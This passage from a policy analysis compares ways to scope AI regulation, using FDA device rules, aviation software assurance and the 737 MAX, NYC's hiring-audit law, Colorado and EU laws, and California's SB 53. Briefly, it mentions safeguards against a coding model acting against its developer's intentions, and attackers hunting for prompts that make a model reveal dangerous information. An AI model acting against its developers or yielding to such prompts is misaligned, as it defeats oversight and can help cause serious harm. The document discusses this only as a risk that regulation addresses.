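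The new guidance is looser. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the FDA will exempt certain wearables that monitor people without piercing the skin. It will also use "enforcement discretion" for certain prediction software, meaning that it could treat the software as a device but chooses not to apply the rules. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. A day after issuing the new guidance, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on how makers should clinically evaluate medical software.

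Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* finds more flexibility but no wholesale revision. Both point toward lighter regulation, which matters for any proposal to leave high-impact systems to existing law. Existing law is strongest in medicine, yet the FDA moved part of the boundary of what it regulates with a document that isn't legally binding.

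Products can also avoid regulation as medical devices by making no medical claims. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises makers of wellness products to check that their labels and marketing mention only general wellness, not specific diseases. The developer of a general chatbot can avoid regulation even more easily, by calling it a general-purpose assistant and stating in the terms of use that it doesn't give medical advice, even while millions of people ask it about chest pain.

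The US government runs a chatbot like this. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects in September 2026 and found some of its answers wrong. Meanwhile, according to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. If Mesko is right, every American who asks a chatbot for medical advice is using a product that the FDA has not authorised for that purpose.

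The FDA can consider what a product does as well as how its maker describes it. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns companies that functions suggesting a clinical decision can bring a product under FDA oversight. But a regulator that used this power on a general chatbot would have to decide which of its many functions was the medical one.

A trigger based on claims may also discourage honesty. Suppose a chatbot's developer carefully tests how well people choose the right level of care with its help and advertises the results. The advertisement could look like a medical claim and make the chatbot a medical device. A competitor that tested nothing and said nothing would stay outside the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to triggers based on capability tests applies here too.

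Basing disclosure duties on actual use would partly close the intended-use gap, because a developer couldn't avoid them by rewriting its terms. The gap is therefore a good reason to give developers of widely used general models some duties of their own, but it does little to justify limiting those duties to catastrophic risk.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA proposed judging the risk of medical devices that use generative AI by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. These criteria are close to the older international grid, but the first also suits systems that act on their own, for example by ordering a test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It also asks the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition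 of a device, which would leave the regulation of most general chatbots unchanged.

The paper drew more than 500 comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for testing before sale, but hospitals still need to do some of the evaluation because the same product can perform differently in different hospitals, as the sepsis tool did.

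Hospitals that build their own AI raise another question of scope. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. South Korea has a similar difficulty with banks that build their own software to assess loans.

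### Where the comparison with frontier models fails

Premarket approval requires the FDA to find that a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for the use on its label. The agency can do this for a pacemaker because it knows who will receive one and what happens to such patients without it. Congress's FRONTIER Act would require outside verifiers to make a similar judgement about the largest developers' safeguards, even though a frontier model has no single intended use for which to weigh benefits and risks.

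An intended-use label also restrains only people who mean to follow it. A hospital has good reasons to use a diagnostic tool as its maker intended, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore a model's intended use. The FDA's system deals mainly with products that fail at their intended task, while the worst fears about frontier models concern products that work very well when people misuse them.

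The 510(k) route would be especially unsuitable for frontier models. It asks a maker to show that a new product is like an old one, whereas the most important tests of a frontier model look for capabilities its predecessor lacked. A frontier model can also be dangerous before its release, while an unapproved implant in a warehouse can't hurt a patient.

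## How aviation software is regulated: by the consequences of failure

Aviation regulators classify equipment by what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if the equipment failed, so an aircraft maker can't change the class of a piece of equipment by changing its label, as the maker of a medical device often can. The rules cover nearly everything installed on an airliner, including the seat-back screens, and the amount of work required depends on the class.

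### From hazard to assurance level

Engineers begin by listing what each system on the aircraft does, and then work out what would follow if each function stopped or went wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes five classes of failure in guidance on airliner systems, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

- **No safety effect:** passengers or cabin crew may be inconvenienced.
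- **Minor:** the pilots have slightly more to do, or passengers feel some discomfort.
- **Major:** safety margins shrink significantly, or the pilots have significantly more to do, and people may suffer injuries.
- **Hazardous:** the pilots are too overloaded to do their jobs reliably, or a few people other than the pilots suffer serious or fatal injuries.
- **Catastrophic:** two or more people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

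The classification doesn't depend on whether the law requires the equipment. Airliners must have a public address system, though its failures may be only minor, while an autopilot that no rule requires may have catastrophic ones. Complex software isn't necessarily hard to classify either. A system that predicts windshear (a sudden change in the wind) may be very complex, but the FAA can summarise its failures as false alerts, misleading information and no warning.

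The class of failure then sets the software's level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures without effect (*DesCert*, 2022). The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that American and European regulators accept. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives for each level. Rapita Systems, a software testing company, counts how many require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

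| Worst failure | Allowed frequency of each such failure | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion flight hours | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | Few |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Other counts give slightly lower figures for the last column, with 30 at Level A. The independent checker can work for the same company, so this check is a weaker safeguard than the outside audits in Illinois's frontier law.

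The largest jump in the number of objectives is between Levels D and C. Levels A and B have almost the same number, but some objectives become stricter at higher levels. For example, suppose one line of a program lowers the aircraft's nose only if the speed is low and the flaps are up. At Level C, the developer's tests must run that line at least once, so a single test with both conditions true is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the program does not lower the nose. Level A requires three tests, because the developer must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests.

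### One failure in a billion hours

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from Concorde. The FAA recounts that in the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours, and thought that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all system faults together. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

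10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would fly 75 million hours. Any one kind of catastrophic failure would have at most about a 7% chance of happening in that time.

A manufacturer needs more than a low calculated probability of failure to get approval. In general, the design must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the manufacturer can't rely on its calculation if experience shows that the failure does happen.

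Failure rates make sense for pumps and sensors, which wear out at a rate that engineers can measure. Software fails because of mistakes in the program, which give the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and nobody knows in advance how often they will. Testing can't establish a very low failure rate either. By the rule of thumb used earlier for a hospital's test conversations, a company would need about three billion hours of faultless running to be 95% confident that its program fails less than once in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer.

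Regulators therefore accept evidence of how carefully a company developed and checked its software, and expect more care where a failure would do more damage. Nobody has shown that Level A software fails less often than once in a billion hours, although tables like Rapita's list that rate beside the level.

ITIF criticizes South Korea's AI law for relying on reports about process, and aviation regulation relies on them too. But aviation's objectives are fixed, so inspectors can check whether a company has met them. California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves frontier developers to set their own thresholds.

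### The same code in two places

Suppose a company writes fifty lines of code that calculate an aircraft's altitude from the air pressure outside. An entertainment system uses the code to show passengers their altitude on a map. If the code is wrong, a passenger might read 31,000 feet when the aircraft is at 35,000. That error doesn't affect safety, so the software is Level E and DO-178C sets no objectives for it. The maker still has to show that the equipment can't start a fire, give a passenger an electric shock or disturb the flight controls, but the FAA expects a fairly simple review of the installation to be enough.

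Now suppose the same fifty lines are in a system that lands the aircraft automatically. A wrong altitude could cause the system to fly the aircraft into the ground before the pilots could react, so the software is Level A. The company needs written requirements for the calculation, a trace from each requirement to the code and the tests, independent checks and the strictest kind of test coverage. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, states that applicants should satisfy all the objectives for the level assigned. The company would have to do all the work it had skipped before it could use its map code in the landing system.

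The map's low level depends on keeping the entertainment system separate from the flight computers. If an update let the entertainment system send them data, engineers would have to reclassify its failures.

Aviation also avoids the EU's problem with unlisted AI uses, because engineers have to consider every function on the aircraft, though the harmless ones need little further work. Under a similar scale for AI, the company behind the Texas job advertisement could record in a page or two why its advert does little harm, while the maker of the triage classifier would face requirements closer to Level A.

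### Who sees the evidence

Aircraft makers give their test evidence to the regulator and don't normally publish it, so a passenger can't look up how the autopilot was tested. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recommends aviation's documentation rules as a model for transparency in frontier AI, but the transparency it describes consists of records that authorities can audit.

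The public learns much more after a crash. Under international rules, the country where it happened investigates and publishes a final report, to prevent another accident rather than assign blame. These reports often describe particular components and design decisions in detail, so other manufacturers can learn from them. The public will learn less under the EU's AI Act, because reports of serious incidents go only to the authorities.

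Publishing findings after an accident works well in aviation partly because nobody can hide an airliner crash. But a hiring tool can mark down women without anyone noticing. For that kind of harm, investigating afterwards is a poor substitute for disclosing test results beforehand.

### Reused components and approved companies

Aviation regulators classify software by the damage its failure could do, but they also have rules that apply to a component across different aircraft and rules that apply to whole companies.

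A software component such as an operating system may run inside equipment from many manufacturers. Under FAA Advisory Circular 20-148, issued in 2004, the developer can ask the FAA to accept the component once it has gone through approval as part of an actual project. Later customers can then reuse the evidence. The developer must tell them which objectives it has fully met, partly met or left to them, and describe any limits on how they may use the component. Each customer must still test the component in its own equipment and assess what a failure there would do.

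AI law could borrow this arrangement. If developers had to list what they had tested in a model and what they had left to their customers, the start-up with the hiring tool would know whether it still had to test for bias. But the arrangement depends on the component staying the same, so it wouldn't work if a developer changed its model without telling customers.

Regulators also approve companies. In the EU, a company that designs airliners must show EASA that it has a reliable system for controlling and checking its designs. Once approved, it can approve its own minor changes. In the United States, the FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve certain work on its behalf, as it has done with Boeing. Unlike the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI, these approvals support, rather than replace, the approval of each aircraft design.

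### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, false readings from one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly as if it were too high.

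Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board said in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly notice the tail moving, pull the nose back up and follow an existing procedure for a similar fault. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate a sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

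The classification directly affected the design, because a function can depend on a single sensor if its failure would be major, but not if it would be catastrophic. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS's use of one sensor met the certification requirements, given Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond. More testing of the code probably wouldn't have helped, because the software did what its specification required.

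MCAS also became more powerful during development. The first version worked only at high speed, needed a second signal that the aircraft was manoeuvring hard, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing left the classification at major. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not.

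Boeing employees acting for the FAA had approved much of the work. In October 2019, a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's plans for it independently. The certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, so separate groups received information about it in fragments.

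A House of Representatives committee found worse problems in 2020. In 2013 Boeing staff had discussed not describing MCAS as a new function, because that description might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the result catastrophic. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

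The rules covered MCAS from the beginning. They failed because its classification was wrong, and the company that benefited from a lower class had done much of the classifying. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, since companies decide for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list qualifies for an exception. A compute threshold is harder to dispute, but it would not have covered MCAS, which needed no AI training.

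Any law based on impact should therefore require an independent party to check a system's classification as well as its tests, and to check the classification again when the system gains more authority. For example, a triage classifier might suggest an order of patients to a nurse, and a later version might set the order itself, which would matter more than most changes to the model.

Congress tightened the law on aircraft certification in December 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of that change. Manufacturers should consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. Whenever they change an approved aircraft, they should at least assess whether the original safety analysis still applies. Makers of AI systems often rely on an assumption like Boeing's when they say that a person will review the output. EASA (2026) warned in a conference paper on AI that just placing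 a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Why learned models fit the rules poorly

Aviation software standards assume that a person designed the program and can explain it. Engineers start with a requirement for the aircraft, divide it into smaller requirements, and link each of those to code and tests. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains how machine learning breaks these links. A neural network that recognises runway signs may contain thousands of numbers, and nobody can say which of them carry out the requirement to tell one sign from another. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also identifies this as a gap in current certification.

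Test coverage also becomes much less informative. An ordinary program takes different paths through its code for different inputs, so running every path is a demanding test. But many neural networks do the same arithmetic whatever the input. Testing one on a few pictures might run every line of its code while showing almost nothing about how well it reads signs in fog.

Regulators broadly agree that existing aviation standards don't adequately cover machine learning. *Technical Discipline*, a 2024 FAA page on machine learning, states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, has consulted on a special condition for machine learning because the existing specifications for smaller aeroplanes don't cover it adequately.

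Researchers have had some success at the lower levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned model can satisfy the Level D objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) tried the harder Level C with a neural network that reads runway signs, and examined 23 objectives:

- the developers met 14 directly;
- they covered four by testing the network itself instead of the finished program;
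- they justified five by pointing to safeguards in the design around the network.

The analysis left out areas that machine learning hardly affects, such as project planning. Neither paper addresses Level A, the category for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

### What the FAA and EASA plan to do

The FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first, such as small drones and functions whose failure would have minor consequences. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. A company can use flight data to retrain a learned model, but each new version must go through safety assurance before use. The agency regards learning AI as a research problem because nobody can check its future versions in advance.

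Machine learning has already helped to design some aviation software. The newest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses risk models developed with machine learning, while the earlier system used rules that engineers built around particular scenarios.

In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It planned to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026 but gave no date for formal guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still recommended new standards and certification processes.

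EASA has gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI, which also adapt the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal, due in 2026, will apply the general specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. For the longer term, a concept paper that EASA released in June covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present.

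EASA's conference paper suggests a rule for AI tools that companies use on the ground. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need its own approval. If a safety-related task relies on the output without such a check, the tool should need approval as strict as the risk requires. The same test would suit many high-impact systems. A program that drafts a hospital letter for a doctor to check would need less scrutiny than one that sends the letter itself, provided the doctor actually checks it.

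Warwick's *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* reports that the EU and the United States are struggling to align their approaches because they make rules so differently. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft in both markets, so they may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one learned model.

### General-purpose models have no list of functions

Aviation's method starts with a list of a system's functions, and a frontier model doesn't have one. Its developer could write down "answers questions", but the possible harm from that function ranges from a spoiled meal to a nerve gas attack. The main obstacle is this range of outcomes, more than the model's complexity. Engineers can classify the windshear system, which is also complex, because it can fail in only a few ways. A chatbot can write almost anything, and the effects depend on who reads the output and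 what software the chatbot controls.

Failure rates are also a poor measure of risk when people are trying to do harm. A random fault with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash will probably never cause one. But if one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal something dangerous, attackers will search for that prompt and share it when they find it.

Kierans and colleagues accept that frontier models differ from high-risk applications, but their recommendation to copy aviation's record-keeping still holds despite that difference. A regulator needs good records to find out how a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities and who approved its internal use, even if the developer can't list the model's functions.

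The comparison with aviation software is much closer for products with a specific job, including those built on frontier models. The maker of a triage assistant can ask what happens if the software puts someone with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and whether a nurse would notice in time. It can also treat the model as a component that will sometimes be wrong, as the developers of the runway sign classifier did. A simple fixed rule could send every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse, whatever the model recommended.

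For deliberate misuse, airport security is a better comparison than software assurance. After the attacks of September 2001, authorities had airlines fit stronger cockpit doors and screened passengers more thoroughly, without trying to calculate the chance of a hijacking per flight hour. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly prefer to defend the places where attackers would use a model's output. But a hijacker has to get past the guards and the cockpit door, while anyone can download a model with published weights and use it in private.

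## What each scope costs, and whether firms comply

Records of how AI disclosure laws work go back only a few years, compared with decades for medical and aviation rules. The most useful come from New York City, which has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Colorado and the EU passed broader laws on high-impact systems, then replaced or postponed them before companies had to comply. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

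### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, not on the companies that make the software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

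Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) studied how employers were responding to the law about four months after it took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers were a random sample, mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for lower-paid work. The researchers verified the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

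Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have decided the law didn't cover its tool, or have finished an audit and not published it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying.

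The definition of a covered tool causes much of the problem. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same ranking software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says its recruiters give the ranking. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right, but applicants couldn't check.

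The audits that employers published look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

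Employers had a reason to hide bad results, though this doesn't prove that they did. Anyone suing over discrimination can use a low ratio on a public website as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

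Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. (Their firm offers help with such audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.) The auditors therefore found these problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and did not review employers that had posted nothing.

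The department mostly waited for complaints. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline wouldn't have helped much, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

The city blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations itself. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

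### Colorado's first law never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to manage the risk of discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he said legislators should make it less burdensome. Legislators later moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect.

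Businesses pushed hardest to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act. Many in the technology industry feared the law would cause companies to avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement while a federal court considered the case. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. The law never took effect, so nobody found out whether companies would have avoided the state.

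The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out what remains:

- Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations.
- Deployers must tell people that they use the tool, and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days.
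- People can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision.

The start-up with the hiring tool would thus have to disclose a known bias against women, but the law no longer requires an impact assessment that might reveal one. A company that tests less will have fewer known limitations to report. The law also largely exempts health care providers covered by federal privacy law, and most of its requirements don't apply to FDA-regulated medical devices, so the hospital triage classifier would probably be exempt from nearly all of the law. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises these exemptions and the ban on private lawsuits.

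The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general published interim draft rules in October 2026. Businesses and consumer groups both objected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

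One disputed rule in Colorado's draft would address the main fault in New York City's law. It presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision agreed with it. A deployer can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that someone reviewed the application independently. Crenshaw objects that the presumption covers reviewers who reach the same conclusion as the software for their own reasons. It does, but the employer would be able to show that those reasons were separate. Without the presumption, Colorado could end up like New York City, where employers can simply say that their recruiters decided for themselves.

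### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the EU's high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The main reason was that the technical standards for compliance weren't ready, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies had also asked for relief. In European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), start-ups and smaller firms complained of overlapping transparency duties, duplicate assessments and enforcement that varied between countries.

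The European Commission first proposed delaying the rules until standards and other support were available, for up to 16 months, eeNews Europe reported. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the rules should now start even if the standards are late again. White & Case thinks the delay gives companies more time without greatly reducing the work. Smaller firms do get simpler documentation, lighter quality management duties and lower penalties.

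*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) criticises the EU for making substantive changes without fully assessing their effects. It warns that some of them could weaken protections for fundamental rights.

Events in Colorado and the EU are evidence that broad laws attract strong opposition before they take effect. They don't show whether such laws work, because companies never had to comply. Frontier laws have faced similar opposition, as the veto of SB 1047 showed.

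### SB 53's first year

California's reports on SB 53 will start by 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains that the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will publish reports based on whistleblower disclosures. Both will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which company had an incident. Neither report is meant to list which companies have complied.

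Outsiders can do some of that checking, because large frontier developers must post their safety frameworks online. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, before the act took effect.

The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated this coding model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

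The dispute shows one advantage of public frameworks, since the Midas Project could compare a promise with a release, while job applicants in New York City have nothing similar to compare. It also shows the weakness of letting companies write their own rules, because the company that drafted the ambiguous sentence also gets to interpret it first.

A missing transparency report can be hard to interpret under SB 53 too. The developer may have broken the law, or it may have trained the model with less than 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates of compute can't show which is true, as the Claude models showed. California could remove much of this doubt by requiring developers to state whether each model they release is above or below that threshold, since a false statement would then be a violation in itself.

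### How much the large developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the most detailed public scores for disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. They asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, and let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

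| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition added companies and made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the compute and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

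The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law improved disclosure, but it does show what the law would need to improve. Companies usually reported many tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments, but those summaries might still leave out the details needed to repeat the tests and the extent of the overlap.

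Companies were also particularly secretive about training compute, the quantity that decides whether SB 53 covers them.

The best scores came from companies that sell mainly to other businesses, which may be able to demand information that consumers can't. Openness in this top group also had little to do with compute thresholds. The AI21 model whose compute was public in 2024 took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of California's threshold.

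Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks 13 organisations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on private disclosure rather than publication.

### Cost per firm times number of firms

Most published cost figures are forecasts, and they cover different things. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a maker €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost each user of a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

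A study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and its partners found a much larger cost for some makers. A company without a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

More recent figures estimate the savings from relaxing the rules. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings at up to €5 billion by 2029 for the EU's whole package of digital reforms, of which AI is one part. eeNews Europe reports that simpler AI documentation for small and mid-sized companies should save €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre calls the estimates for the package simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses.

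A rough comparison needs only one formula:

total cost = cost per firm × number of firms

We assume that a large frontier developer employs 20 people on safety reporting at €300,000 each and spends €4 million on outside evaluators, for a total of €10 million a year. The number of firms in each row below is also assumed. The other costs are near the middle of the Commission's and CEPS's ranges.

| Who pays, and for what | Cost per firm | Firms | Total |
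|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers: tests and reports | €10 million a year | 5 | €50 million a year |
| Makers of high-impact systems: compliance and verification for one system each | €12,000 once | 10,000 | €120 million |
| Makers without quality management: setting it up | €250,000 once | 5,000 | €1.25 billion |
| Users of high-impact systems: human oversight | €6,500 a year | 50,000 | €325 million a year |

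On these assumptions, covering high-impact systems costs far more in total, even though each frontier developer pays much more than any other company. The result depends heavily on how many makers have to set up quality management from scratch, as a start-up selling hiring software probably would and a medical device company probably wouldn't.

The cost also matters more to a small company. Large developers under SB 53 have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so €10 million is at most about 2% of their revenue. For a thirty-person company with €4 million in annual revenue, a €250,000 quality system would take more than 6%.

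The higher total also pays for human oversight, which costs €6.50 per decision if each of the 50,000 users makes 1,000 decisions a year about patients, applicants or borrowers. That seems reasonable for deciding who gets a job or sees a doctor first, provided the oversight catches errors. The €50 million a year for frontier models would pay for itself if it prevented one €1 billion disaster every 20 years, but nobody knows whether publishing safety frameworks would do that.

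### Small firms, adoption and inspectors

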